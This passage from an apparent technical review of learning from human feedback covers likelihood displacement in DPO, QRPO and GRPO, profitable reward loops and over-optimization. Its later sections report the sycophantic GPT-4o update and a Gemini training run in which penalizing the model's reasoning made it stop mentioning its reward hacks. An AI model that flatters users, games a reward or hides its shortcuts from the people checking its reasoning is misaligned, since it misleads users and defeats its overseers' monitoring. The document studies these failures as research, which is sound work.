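COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including time to check the result. TAMER learned the three direct behaviours but neither of the combined ones. It also tended to forget earlier decisions when taught a new one, so the trainer had to repeat the feedback for them. In the alternate task, training with the cylinder damaged what the robot had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course on the way back.

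TAMER's failure at cylinder navigation is weak evidence against treating feedback as a target value. TAMER spread each score over actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it could not reinforce a whole approach to the cylinder, while a score of +4 in COACH could reinforce actions from minutes earlier. TAMER's forgetting is more relevant, because both learners used the same features. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, and they describe their results as qualitative and give no success rates over repeated trials. The trainer also praised each behaviour less as it improved, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that TAMER does not support this strategy. Steadier scores might have caused less forgetting.

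### A single reward for staying

To show why they thought TAMER forgot, the researchers set up a simpler task. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was in view and move forward if it saw only the cylinder.

1. With only the ball in view, the trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying, which added up to a large score.
2. With only the cylinder in view, the trainer taught the robot to move forward.
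3. The trainer put both objects in view, and the robot correctly stayed.
4. The trainer rewarded it once for staying, and the robot moved forward.

TAMER did this consistently. The cause is the same as in the earlier two-action example, but here the robot also had to combine what it had learned in two scenes. Suppose each action's predicted score is the sum of its weights for the objects in view. The weights for staying are 5 for the ball and 0 for the cylinder, and those for moving forward are 0 and 3.5. With both objects in view, the prediction is 5 for staying and 3.5 for moving forward, so the robot stays. A single reward of 1 then gives an error of −4. At α = 0.25, TAMER lowers both weights for staying by 1, so the prediction for staying falls to 3 and the robot moves forward.

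The prediction for staying when only the ball is in view also falls from 5 to 4, although the trainer gave no new feedback in that scene. Repeated changes like this could explain why TAMER kept forgetting earlier training.

The robot's version of COACH raised the preference for a rewarded action in proportion to the score. With the same numbers, one reward raises both weights for staying by 0.25, and staying leads by 5.5 to 3.5. COACH therefore avoids the shortfall, but the positive score causes mild spillover. Staying now has a weight of 0.25 for the cylinder, which narrows the lead of moving forward when the cylinder is alone.

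### When a positive score should count against a response

Making an action less likely after a positive score can be correct, but it was a mistake on the robot because the scores were not comparable. The large score for staying depended on how many times the trainer had pressed a button, and the score for moving forward came from a scene without the ball. The trainer had never judged moving forward to be better than staying when both objects were in view.

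QRPO, which sets a language model's targets from quantiles, also lowers many responses that score well. A response gains probability only if its quantile is above a threshold that depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Matrenok and colleagues give these values:

| β | Threshold quantile | Share of the reference policy's responses that should gain probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23% |
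| 0.01 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1% |

At β = 0.1, a response at the 0.7 quantile should fall to about half its reference probability, even though it is better than most. A response at the 0.3 quantile should fall to less than 1 percent of its reference probability, so the better response still becomes much more likely relative to the worse one. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so making the best responses much more common means making many fairly good ones rarer. Because the same reward model scores every response against the same threshold, the decrease follows correctly from the ranking, provided that the reward model is right. A person whose standards change during training doesn't score actions on a common scale, so a small positive score from that person is a poor reason to make an action less likely.

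Even a correct threshold can make training hard to control. Matrenok and colleagues tracked QRPO on a dataset where the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01, both became less likely. They got their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where only about one reference response in 400 would be above the threshold. Training then mostly makes responses less likely, and the loss does not control which other responses gain the lost probability. The models improved quickly at first but later got much worse.

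The run at β = 0.1 also showed signs of spillover. The preferred responses lost probability early in training, although their average quantile was 0.14 above the threshold. The rejected responses averaged 0.32 below it, so the push against them was more than twice as strong. Matrenok and colleagues think this push also lowered the probability of the preferred responses until the model learned to distinguish them from the rejected ones.

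### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in DPO. It defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. The displacement is benign if the lost probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

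DPO's loss lets both responses fall as long as the gap between them widens. To find out why they do, Razin and colleagues used the simplest case they could. They trained a model on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred answer | Some of the answers that gained |
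|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |

The last case is benign, since the model only changed how it wrote the same answer. In the other three, some of the probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long responses, large numbers of training examples, limited model capacity or the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. The effect appeared here with one prompt and one token, and also in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

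The explanation lies in how a language model chooses a token. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and has another list for each possible token. The dot product of the two lists is the token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose each list has two numbers, one for negative meaning and one for emphasis:

- "No" is (2, 0).
- "Never" is (3, 1).
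- "Yes" is (−2, 0).

To make "No" beat "Never", DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between them, (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1). This is a move away from emphasis, but also away from negative meaning. Half a step in this direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +1. The probabilities then change as follows:

| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
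| At the start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After half a step | 65% | 5% | 30% |
| After a full step | 23% | 1% | 77% |

The lead of "No" over "Never" grows each time, as the loss is designed to ensure, but "Yes" becomes the most likely answer. This example leaves out that training also changes the tokens' lists, but Razin and colleagues prove that the main point still holds when it does. A preferred token does worse the more its list resembles the rejected token's, and the tokens that gain most are those whose lists point in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. Their proof simplifies a real network by treating hidden states as numbers that training can adjust freely.

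### A target for the gap is not enough

Setting a target value did not prevent this in the single-token experiments. Razin and colleagues repeated them with IPO, a variant of DPO that trains the gap between two responses towards a fixed margin instead of widening it indefinitely, and got similar results.

The example above shows why. Half a step widens the gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" by 1. If the target were to widen the gap by that amount, training would stop there, with the probability of "No" down from 80 to 65 percent. A margin limits the drop, but the learner still moves in the same direction to widen the gap. The proof also covers REBEL, because its target is a difference between two responses too.

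### How training on refusals reduced refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES. They add up the model's hidden states along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the dot product of the preferred response's sum with itself. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly.

The researchers ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. However, CHES partly measures length, because a longer rejected response usually raises the score.

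The most worrying result came from safety training, which made two chat models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. The researchers had each model write two responses to each prompt, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusing to complying. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the better one. Both were refusals over 70 percent of the time, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts.

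This is strong evidence that displacement can make training do the opposite of what was intended, since the models had no competing goal such as being helpful, but it does not show that displacement usually does so. Few developers would deliberately build a safety dataset mostly from pairs of refusals, although they could do so by accident if a fairly safe model generates its own training pairs. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general ability, so displacement may often be benign. The risk is probably higher in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made mathematical reasoning worse, and points out that only a few responses to a mathematical problem are correct.

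### Correct answers that lose probability under GRPO

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that correct answers can gain very little probability, or even lose some, during GRPO training. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. A similar problem arises from training on fixed pairs, but it can occur in GRPO even though GRPO trains on fresh responses from the current model and rewards each one separately.

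Small models wrote eight answers to each math question, and the researchers kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question they applied one GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers, and reset the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, right answers lost probability on a significant share of the questions. With two Qwen models, many gains were tiny. When the researchers removed the negative weights on wrong answers, the log-probability of the right answers to many of these questions rose several times as much.

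A wrong answer can contain a lot of correct work. In one example, a model had to count the odd prime numbers below 30. It listed the primes correctly, then left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in that answer the same negative weight, including the correct steps, which a right answer would also contain. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have answers marked wrong that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format.

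Negative weights can also do harm when responses have no features in common. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose a softmax policy gives 85 percent to a common wrong answer, 14 percent to the right answer and 1 percent to a rare wrong answer. Training against the rare answer raises the logits of the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the common wrong answer gains most. With a step size of 0.5, the common wrong answer rises to 89 percent and the right answer falls to 10 percent. The effect is weaker when the penalised answer was already common, which is one reason to train on a model's own recent mistakes.

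Removing negative weights is not a good solution, because it lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five math benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. About half of that loss comes from a single problem on AIME 2024, a test with only 30 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Deng and colleagues also found questions where the likelihood of right answers rose more with the negative weights than without them. The squeezing effect makes the right answer more likely if it is already the most likely one.

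### How search agents collapse

The problem can build up over a long training run. In December 2025, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO training of such models often collapses, with the reward suddenly falling to zero. The researchers describe three stages:

1. The reward rises, but the likelihood of correct responses hardly changes.
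2. The likelihood of correct responses slowly falls while the reward keeps rising. In one run this lasted from about step 60 to step 120.
3. The likelihood falls sharply, the gradients become very large and training collapses.

In single-update tests like those on the math questions, correct responses lost likelihood on more than half the questions late in training.

Search makes spillover more likely because a good search often comes before a wrong answer. In the earlier group of four responses, GRPO's weights were 0.75 for the right one and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all four begin with the same search, the weights on that search add up to 0. If the three wrong responses instead share a differently worded but equally good search, that wording receives a total weight of −0.75. Lowering the probability of that wording also lowers the probability of the similar search in the right response.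 By step 140, the first search in about 60 percent of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a search in a right response.

The lack of progress in the first stage is not a fault in itself. If nearly every response begins with a good search, that search is no better than the model's average, so its advantage should be close to zero. The later fall is harder to justify, because the model eventually began its responses with meaningless text.

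The researchers' remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an action in a response with average or above-average reward becomes less likely. The penalty applies only to the tokens that lost probability. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four versions of Qwen2.5 tested, while LLDS kept training stable. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0 percent accuracy with LLDS and 35.0 percent with GRPO. The GRPO score came from its best saved version before the collapse, so the gain did not come only from avoiding a broken model.

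This supports the claim that falling likelihood contributes to the collapse, but does not fully prove it, because the penalty also limits how far each update can move the policy, which could itself stabilize training. Other researchers have attributed the collapse to differences between the program that generates responses and the one that trains on them. Deng and colleagues object that such accounts do not explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO on the same task. PPO's critic can give each token its own baseline, so PPO may be better at crediting a good search that comes before a bad answer.

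### Filtering, imitation and smaller penalties

**Filtering the data** worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more, so the method requires discarding at least 85 percent of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, and its method, which keeps them, outperformed two methods that add a term to DPO's loss. Collecting more varied responses in the first place may be simpler. When Razin and colleagues used responses from many different models, labelled by human raters, the preferred responses became more likely without any filtering.

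**An imitation term** adds −log π(preferred response) to the loss, which penalises the model when the preferred response becomes less likely. This prevented the drop in refusals, although refusal rates rose less than with filtering. The term also trains the model to copy the preferred response, which may be a mistake if people chose the better of two poor answers.

**Token-level penalties** keep all the data but change how strongly training lowers the probability of each part of a response. For GRPO, the math study introduced NTHR, which estimates how much penalising each token in a wrong answer would lower the probability of right answers, and reduces the penalty on the most harmful tokens. In five comparisons, it raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, with a 3-billion-parameter model, came almost entirely from one of the five benchmarks, and scores on two others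 fell. For DPO, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a term that kept preferred responses close to their original likelihood.

### Changing the penalty or the target

DPO's usual KL penalty may allow displacement. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible response or only the responses in the dataset. If it covers only the dataset, and an unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the dataset, the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37 percent of its reference probability. The figure comes from the function that defines the KL penalty, t log t, where t is a response's new probability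 divided by its reference probability. This function is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37.

Pipano and colleagues replace this function with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a separate β for each response, which doubles if the response's probability halves. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts with both methods. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63 percent kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21 percent under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely overall under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO.

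After four passes, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the starting model's only 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for SquaredPO. SquaredPO therefore prevented the damage from overtraining, but its summaries were hardly better than the starting model's. After one pass, DPO did slightly better than SquaredPO, with 51.8 percent against 50.8, although the researchers had not tuned SquaredPO's settings.

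**Absolute targets** give each response its own goal, as QRPO does. In the earlier example, "No" fell from 80 to 65 percent, a log-ratio of about −0.2. DPO's loss still falls in this case because the gap has widened. If "No" had its own target of +0.1, the error would have grown from 0.1 to 0.3, and training would have pushed it back up three times as hard as at the start. An absolute target can therefore correct spillover after it happens, but does not prevent it. The early dip and recovery in QRPO at β = 0.1 is consistent with this, but the evidence is indirect because Matrenok and colleagues did not test QRPO on pairs as similar as two refusals. With a very small β, most responses have negative targets, so training does little to pull them back up.

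### What each reading avoids

Treating feedback as a target value can lead to shortfalls whenever a trainer's scores change scale. It can correct spillover if each response has its own target, but not if the only target is the gap between two responses, as in IPO and REBEL.

The direction reading avoids shortfalls as long as a positive score always gets a positive weight. A baseline removes that guarantee. For example, GRPO gives a partly correct answer a negative weight if the rest of its group scored higher on average. The direction reading also has no built-in correction for spillover. If spillover makes a correct answer less likely, the answer is sampled less often, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it.

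The evidence reading avoids shortfalls when approval always counts in an action's favour, as it does in Advise. Advise also avoids spillover, but only because it keeps separate counts and so does not generalize. DPO also fits the evidence reading, but it does generalize, and the refusal experiment shows that this makes spillover possible.

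## When the learner exploits the feedback

A learner can collect a lot of approval without doing what the trainer wants. In a positive reward cycle, it repeats a loop of behaviour that earns more reward than finishing the task. Whether this happens depends more on how many future scores the learner adds up than on how it interprets each one.

### A loop that pays better than the goal

Suppose a robot is two steps from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away, with an extra +5 on arrival. Walking straight there earns 1 + 6 = 7, and then the episode ends. Stepping forward and back earns only 0.5 every two steps, but the robot can repeat this forever. If rewards are not discounted, the loop earns more than 7 in total within 30 steps.

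Discounting makes the loop less attractive. With a discount factor γ, going to the goal is worth 1 + 6γ and the loop is worth (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²):

| γ | Going to the goal | Stepping forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.97 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 6.9 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 7 | unlimited |

The loop becomes the better choice when γ is above about 0.96. TAMER avoids the loop because it chooses each action using only the next score, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. A step forward always scores higher than a step back, so the robot walks to the goal.

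COACH also avoids this loop if it has no memory of earlier steps, because praise strengthens each step forward and criticism weakens each step back. But a policy-gradient learner that weights each action by the sum of all later scores would learn to circle. So whether feedback is read as a target value or as a direction, the learner is safe here with a short horizon but can fail with a long one.

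People's scoring habits make such loops likely. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, cite an earlier study in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. In their own records of people training TAMER on Tetris and Mountain Car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents couldn't clear 10 lines a game.

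### Agents that planned further ahead

To test the effect of the horizon, Knox and Stone used TAMER's predictions of human scores as rewards for a learner that plans ahead. They took the predictions from TAMER agents that 19 people had trained on Mountain Car. A reinforcement learning program then practised for 4,000 episodes with each set, at several values of γ. They stopped any episode that lasted 400 steps.

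All 19 sets of predictions led to the worst possible performance with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. The agents had still learned to collect predicted approval. In all 19 cases, they collected more of it per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles.

The 19 people had trained an agent that looked one step ahead, so they might have scored a longer-sighted agent differently. A second experiment let people adapt. Each of 42 people recruited online trained an agent in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. The agent updated the value of every square about 40 times per step, using

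V(s) ← max [H(s,a) + γV(s′)],

where H is the predicted score, s′ is the next square and the maximum is over the available actions. This much planning kept the agent close to the best behaviour for the scores it had received, so poor planning is unlikely to explain its failures.

Agents with a higher γ were less likely to reach the goal five times within 300 steps. Compared with γ = 0, the difference was highly significant at γ = 1 and significant at γ = 0.9. It was not significant at γ = 0.7, but each setting had only 7 to 10 trainers.

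Some trainers adapted. At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. But 35 of the 42 sets of predictions still contained at least one profitable loop, including half of the sets from trainers who had mostly punished.

A designer could remove the loops by making every score negative, so that continuing would always lose the agent more points. Knox and Stone reject this because some tasks can also end in failure. An agent that loses points at every step may learn to fail quickly rather than succeed slowly, and the trainer could no longer use praise to show which ending was good.

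### What a one-step horizon costs

With γ = 0, an agent learns which action the trainer likes in each situation but not what the actions are for, so the trainer has to teach every part of the route. If the agent could plan ahead safely, the trainer might only need to teach it where the goal is.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a way to make longer planning work in the same maze. When the agent reached the goal, the program moved it back to the start and let it keep collecting scores, as if the task had no end. In the two-step example, going to the goal now earns 7 points every two steps, compared with 0.5 for the loop, so finishing is the better choice even at γ = 0.99. Scoring every step generously also does no harm, because when no policy can end the task, adding the same amount to every step raises every policy's total equally.

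This time, 20 to 23 people trained the agent at each setting. Success rates were similar for every γ below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone then tested what the successful agents had learned, without further training:

- **Starting off the route.** They placed each agent on 10 squares away from the shortest path. Agents with a higher γ found the goal more often, and 18 of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 reached it from all 10 squares. Part of this difference could come from how often the agents had visited those squares during training.
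- **Blocking the route.** They put an obstacle on the shortest path, two squares from the goal. Nine of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 found another way. Only one of 14 did at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

TAMER's short horizon therefore has a real cost, since its agents cannot easily recover when the taught route stops working.

The remedy also depends on thorough planning. In a larger task, a program cannot update every state many times per step, so it usually concentrates on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone planned this way in the maze, the agent took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 under the original method. They suspect that praise is again the cause, because all values start at 0 and scores are mostly positive, which makes the squares the program updates most often look best. The agent stays near those squares, and the trainer never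 gets a chance to praise the steps close to the goal.

### Scores that leave no profit in a loop

Some extra rewards cannot create a profitable loop. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give each state s a number, Φ(s), which they call its potential. For every move from s to s′, the program adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's reward. Their theorem states that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the potentials are. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantee requires potentials that do not change over time.

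The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task ends in a state with a potential of 0, or if discounting makes the last term vanish, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts from the same state gets the same total, so the ranking of the policies does not change.

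With γ = 1, a designer could set the potential to minus the distance from the goal. A step forward would then earn +1, a step back −1, and a loop 0. The trainer in the first example gave only −0.5 for a step back, so the robot gained 0.5 on each loop.

Exact advantages have the same protection. If the result of each action is certain, the optimal advantage is

A\*(s,a) = r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s).

As Knox and colleagues point out, this is the true reward plus a shaping term with V\* as the potential. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step and γ = 1. The V\* terms cancel around any loop, so a two-step loop earns −2, as it does under the true reward, and the agent gains nothing by circling.

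The same algebra works if feedback is the advantage under the learner's current policy, as COACH assumes, but only while that policy stays the same. As the learner improves, V changes and so does the potential. The classical theorem therefore doesn't cover a program that stores scores from different stages of training and adds them up as rewards. Most people's scores are also far from the optimal advantage, which is never positive.

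### Errors that bring the loop back

A program that learns advantages from comparisons learns them only up to an added constant. If the learned values in the walking task are all 1.5 too high, a step forward earns +1.5 instead of 0, and a step back earns −0.5 instead of −2. Each forward-and-back loop then earns 1 point, so the agent keeps looping and never finishes.

An error in the other direction gives every loop a negative total reward, so an agent may rush to end a task when it would do better to continue. Neither error affects an agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage, because the constant does not change the order of the actions.

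Knox and colleagues predicted which approach would work better from the loop with the highest total learned advantage. If that total is above 0, an agent that adds up the learned advantages should never finish, and if it is below 0, the agent should always finish. They tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, with preferences that a program generated from regret. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. In the other two, both approaches did nearly as well as possible.

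Loops therefore explained the failures well, but failures were uncommon in these small worlds. Knox and colleagues still warn designers not to rely on the sign of the best loop, because they don't know what determines it.

They propose treating a finished task as continuing in a final state where every step earns 0, and including some of those steps in the segments that people compare. Suppose one segment reaches the goal in one step and then waits for two more, while another takes three good steps towards a more distant goal. Neither contains a mistake, so under the regret model people should choose each equally often. To match those choices, training has to give a good step the same value as waiting, which is 0.

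In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, especially with more training data, but not all the way. The effect on performance is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. A chart's caption attributes the improvement to agents that pick the highest advantage, while the main text says that those agents were not noticeably affected. The main text is more plausible, since an added constant should matter only to agents that sum the values.

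Knox and colleagues prefer this fix to shifting the highest advantage in every state to 0 by hand, because that shift could change which policies are best if preferences follow partial return. They found that even with the fix, training often introduced an arbitrary bias for or against ending a task.

### Over-optimization without a loop

A language model trained on single responses cannot gain by circling through a conversation, because training rewards each response only for its own score. The model can still exploit errors in that score. Over-optimization happens when training keeps raising the measured reward while true quality stops improving or falls.

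Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. The reward model scores the first two correctly but badly overrates the third:

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 29.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Misleading | 0.1% | 0 | 4 |

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results as the penalty weakens:

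| β | Probability of the misleading response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| 0.25 | 91% | 3.81 | 0.19 |

At first the model improves because good responses become more common. Then the one response that the reward model overrates becomes dominant. This response was originally so rare that a test of the reward model on typical responses would probably have missed it. Switching from policy gradients to regression would not help, because both methods have the same target policy if they use the same reward and penalty. The error is in the reward signal, and a weak penalty lets the model exploit it more.

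Direct methods such as DPO can over-optimize even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality declined as models moved further from the reference policy, much as it does with an explicit reward model. The decline often began before the first pass through the dataset was complete. In later results, quality also declined when QRPO used a very weak KL penalty (2025) and when DPO made repeated passes through the data (2026).

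The cause is partly different, however. With an explicit reward model, the language model generates new responses, and training reinforces those the reward model overrates. Developers can collect human judgements of these responses and use them to correct the reward model. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so likelihood displacement can raise the probability of responses that nobody has scored, and developers have to sample from the model to notice.

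### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

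A small change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse which response training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher combined reward as long as the ratings carry less than about 43 percent of the total weight. Above that, training favours the flattering answer.

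OpenAI describes its training as making higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, which treats feedback as a direction of improvement. Regression on the same combined reward would also have favoured the flattering answer, so treating feedback as a direction does not seem to have caused the flattery.

A short time horizon is a more plausible cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the ratings themselves were short-term, since a user can click thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good. A model that planned ahead to collect more of the same clicks would have had an even stronger incentive to flatter. The problem was therefore mainly the signal and its weight, and a better remedy would be to ask users later how things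 turned out.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, using measures that included thumbs-up ratings, and those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

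*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalized reward hacking in the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well through shortcuts instead of doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

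These percentages measure different things. If the 26 percent rise refers to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The large drop in hacking-related terms would therefore have been a misleading sign of progress.

Google also examined a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less, but it isn't evidence that the pressure caused the rise in hacking.

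The signal is again at fault here, because the penalty depended on what the model wrote about a shortcut as well as on whether it took one. A direction rule would make reasoning that admits a shortcut less likely, and a reward model trained by regression would learn to give it a low score. Either way, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the admission. A shorter horizon would not help much, because the model would still benefit from leaving out an admission that is penalized immediately.

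Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. This policy keeps the reasoning more useful to people checking whether a model took a shortcut, but the model is still rewarded for the shortcut unless a check of the solution itself catches it.

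## When the size or zero point of feedback is wrong

A trainer who approves of the right behaviour can still mislead the learner by using a different scale from the one the learning rule assumes. To see how much each rule depends on the scale, suppose a trainer multiplies every score by a positive constant or adds the same constant to every score.

### Multiplying and shifting the scores

Under the target rule, multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the choices of a learner that has fully learned the scores, since only their order matters. Adding a constant can affect its choices while it is still learning. If an action always gets a score of f and its prediction starts at 0, then after n scores the prediction is only 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of f, where α is the learning rate. Adding a positive constant therefore raises predictions most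 for the actions that the trainer has scored most often.

Suppose α is 0.5. The better of two actions deserves a score of 1 and has received it once, so its prediction is 0.50. The worse action deserves 0.5 and has received it three times, so its prediction is 0.44. If the trainer had added 1 to every score, the predictions would be 1.00 and 1.31. The learner would then repeat the worse action and might never try the better one again, as the worse action's prediction would climb towards 1.5.

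Multiplying the scores does no such harm if all the predictions start at 0, because they all grow by the same factor. Changing the scale during training does cause harm. For example, the robot that stopped staying after a single reward had learned its high prediction from many rapid key presses.

Under the direction rule, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the step size α. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and that tiny ones can make updates vanish. Optimizers such as AdamW, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, largely cancel a factor that applies to every score, but they cannot correct for one person's scores being ten times as large as another's.

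The noise that a shift adds under the direction rule can be large, even though the shift cancels out on average. Suppose a softmax policy chooses a good action and a bad one equally often, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the good action. The table shows the change in this parameter before multiplying by α:

| Scores for good and bad | Step after good | Step after bad | Average step | Standard deviation |
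|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | +5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the middle row, a learner would need to average about 440 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the average step. With α = 0.5 and a single sample, the probability of the good action rises to 94 percent if the policy tries that action first and falls to 8 percent if it tries the bad one first. The last row subtracts the average reward as a baseline, as Xu and Ding recommend for keeping the noise low.

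Scale has a more lasting effect on methods that fit a language model to a target policy, because that policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Doubling the rewards therefore changes the target in the same way as halving the KL penalty coefficient β. In the earlier example, a model that answered correctly 20 percent of the time had a target of 65 percent. With a reward of 2 for a right answer the target is 93 percent, and with a reward of 0.5 it is 40 percent. More training will not remove this difference. A shift in the rewards cancels exactly if the program computes the partition function Z from the shifted rewards, but not if it reuses the old Z.

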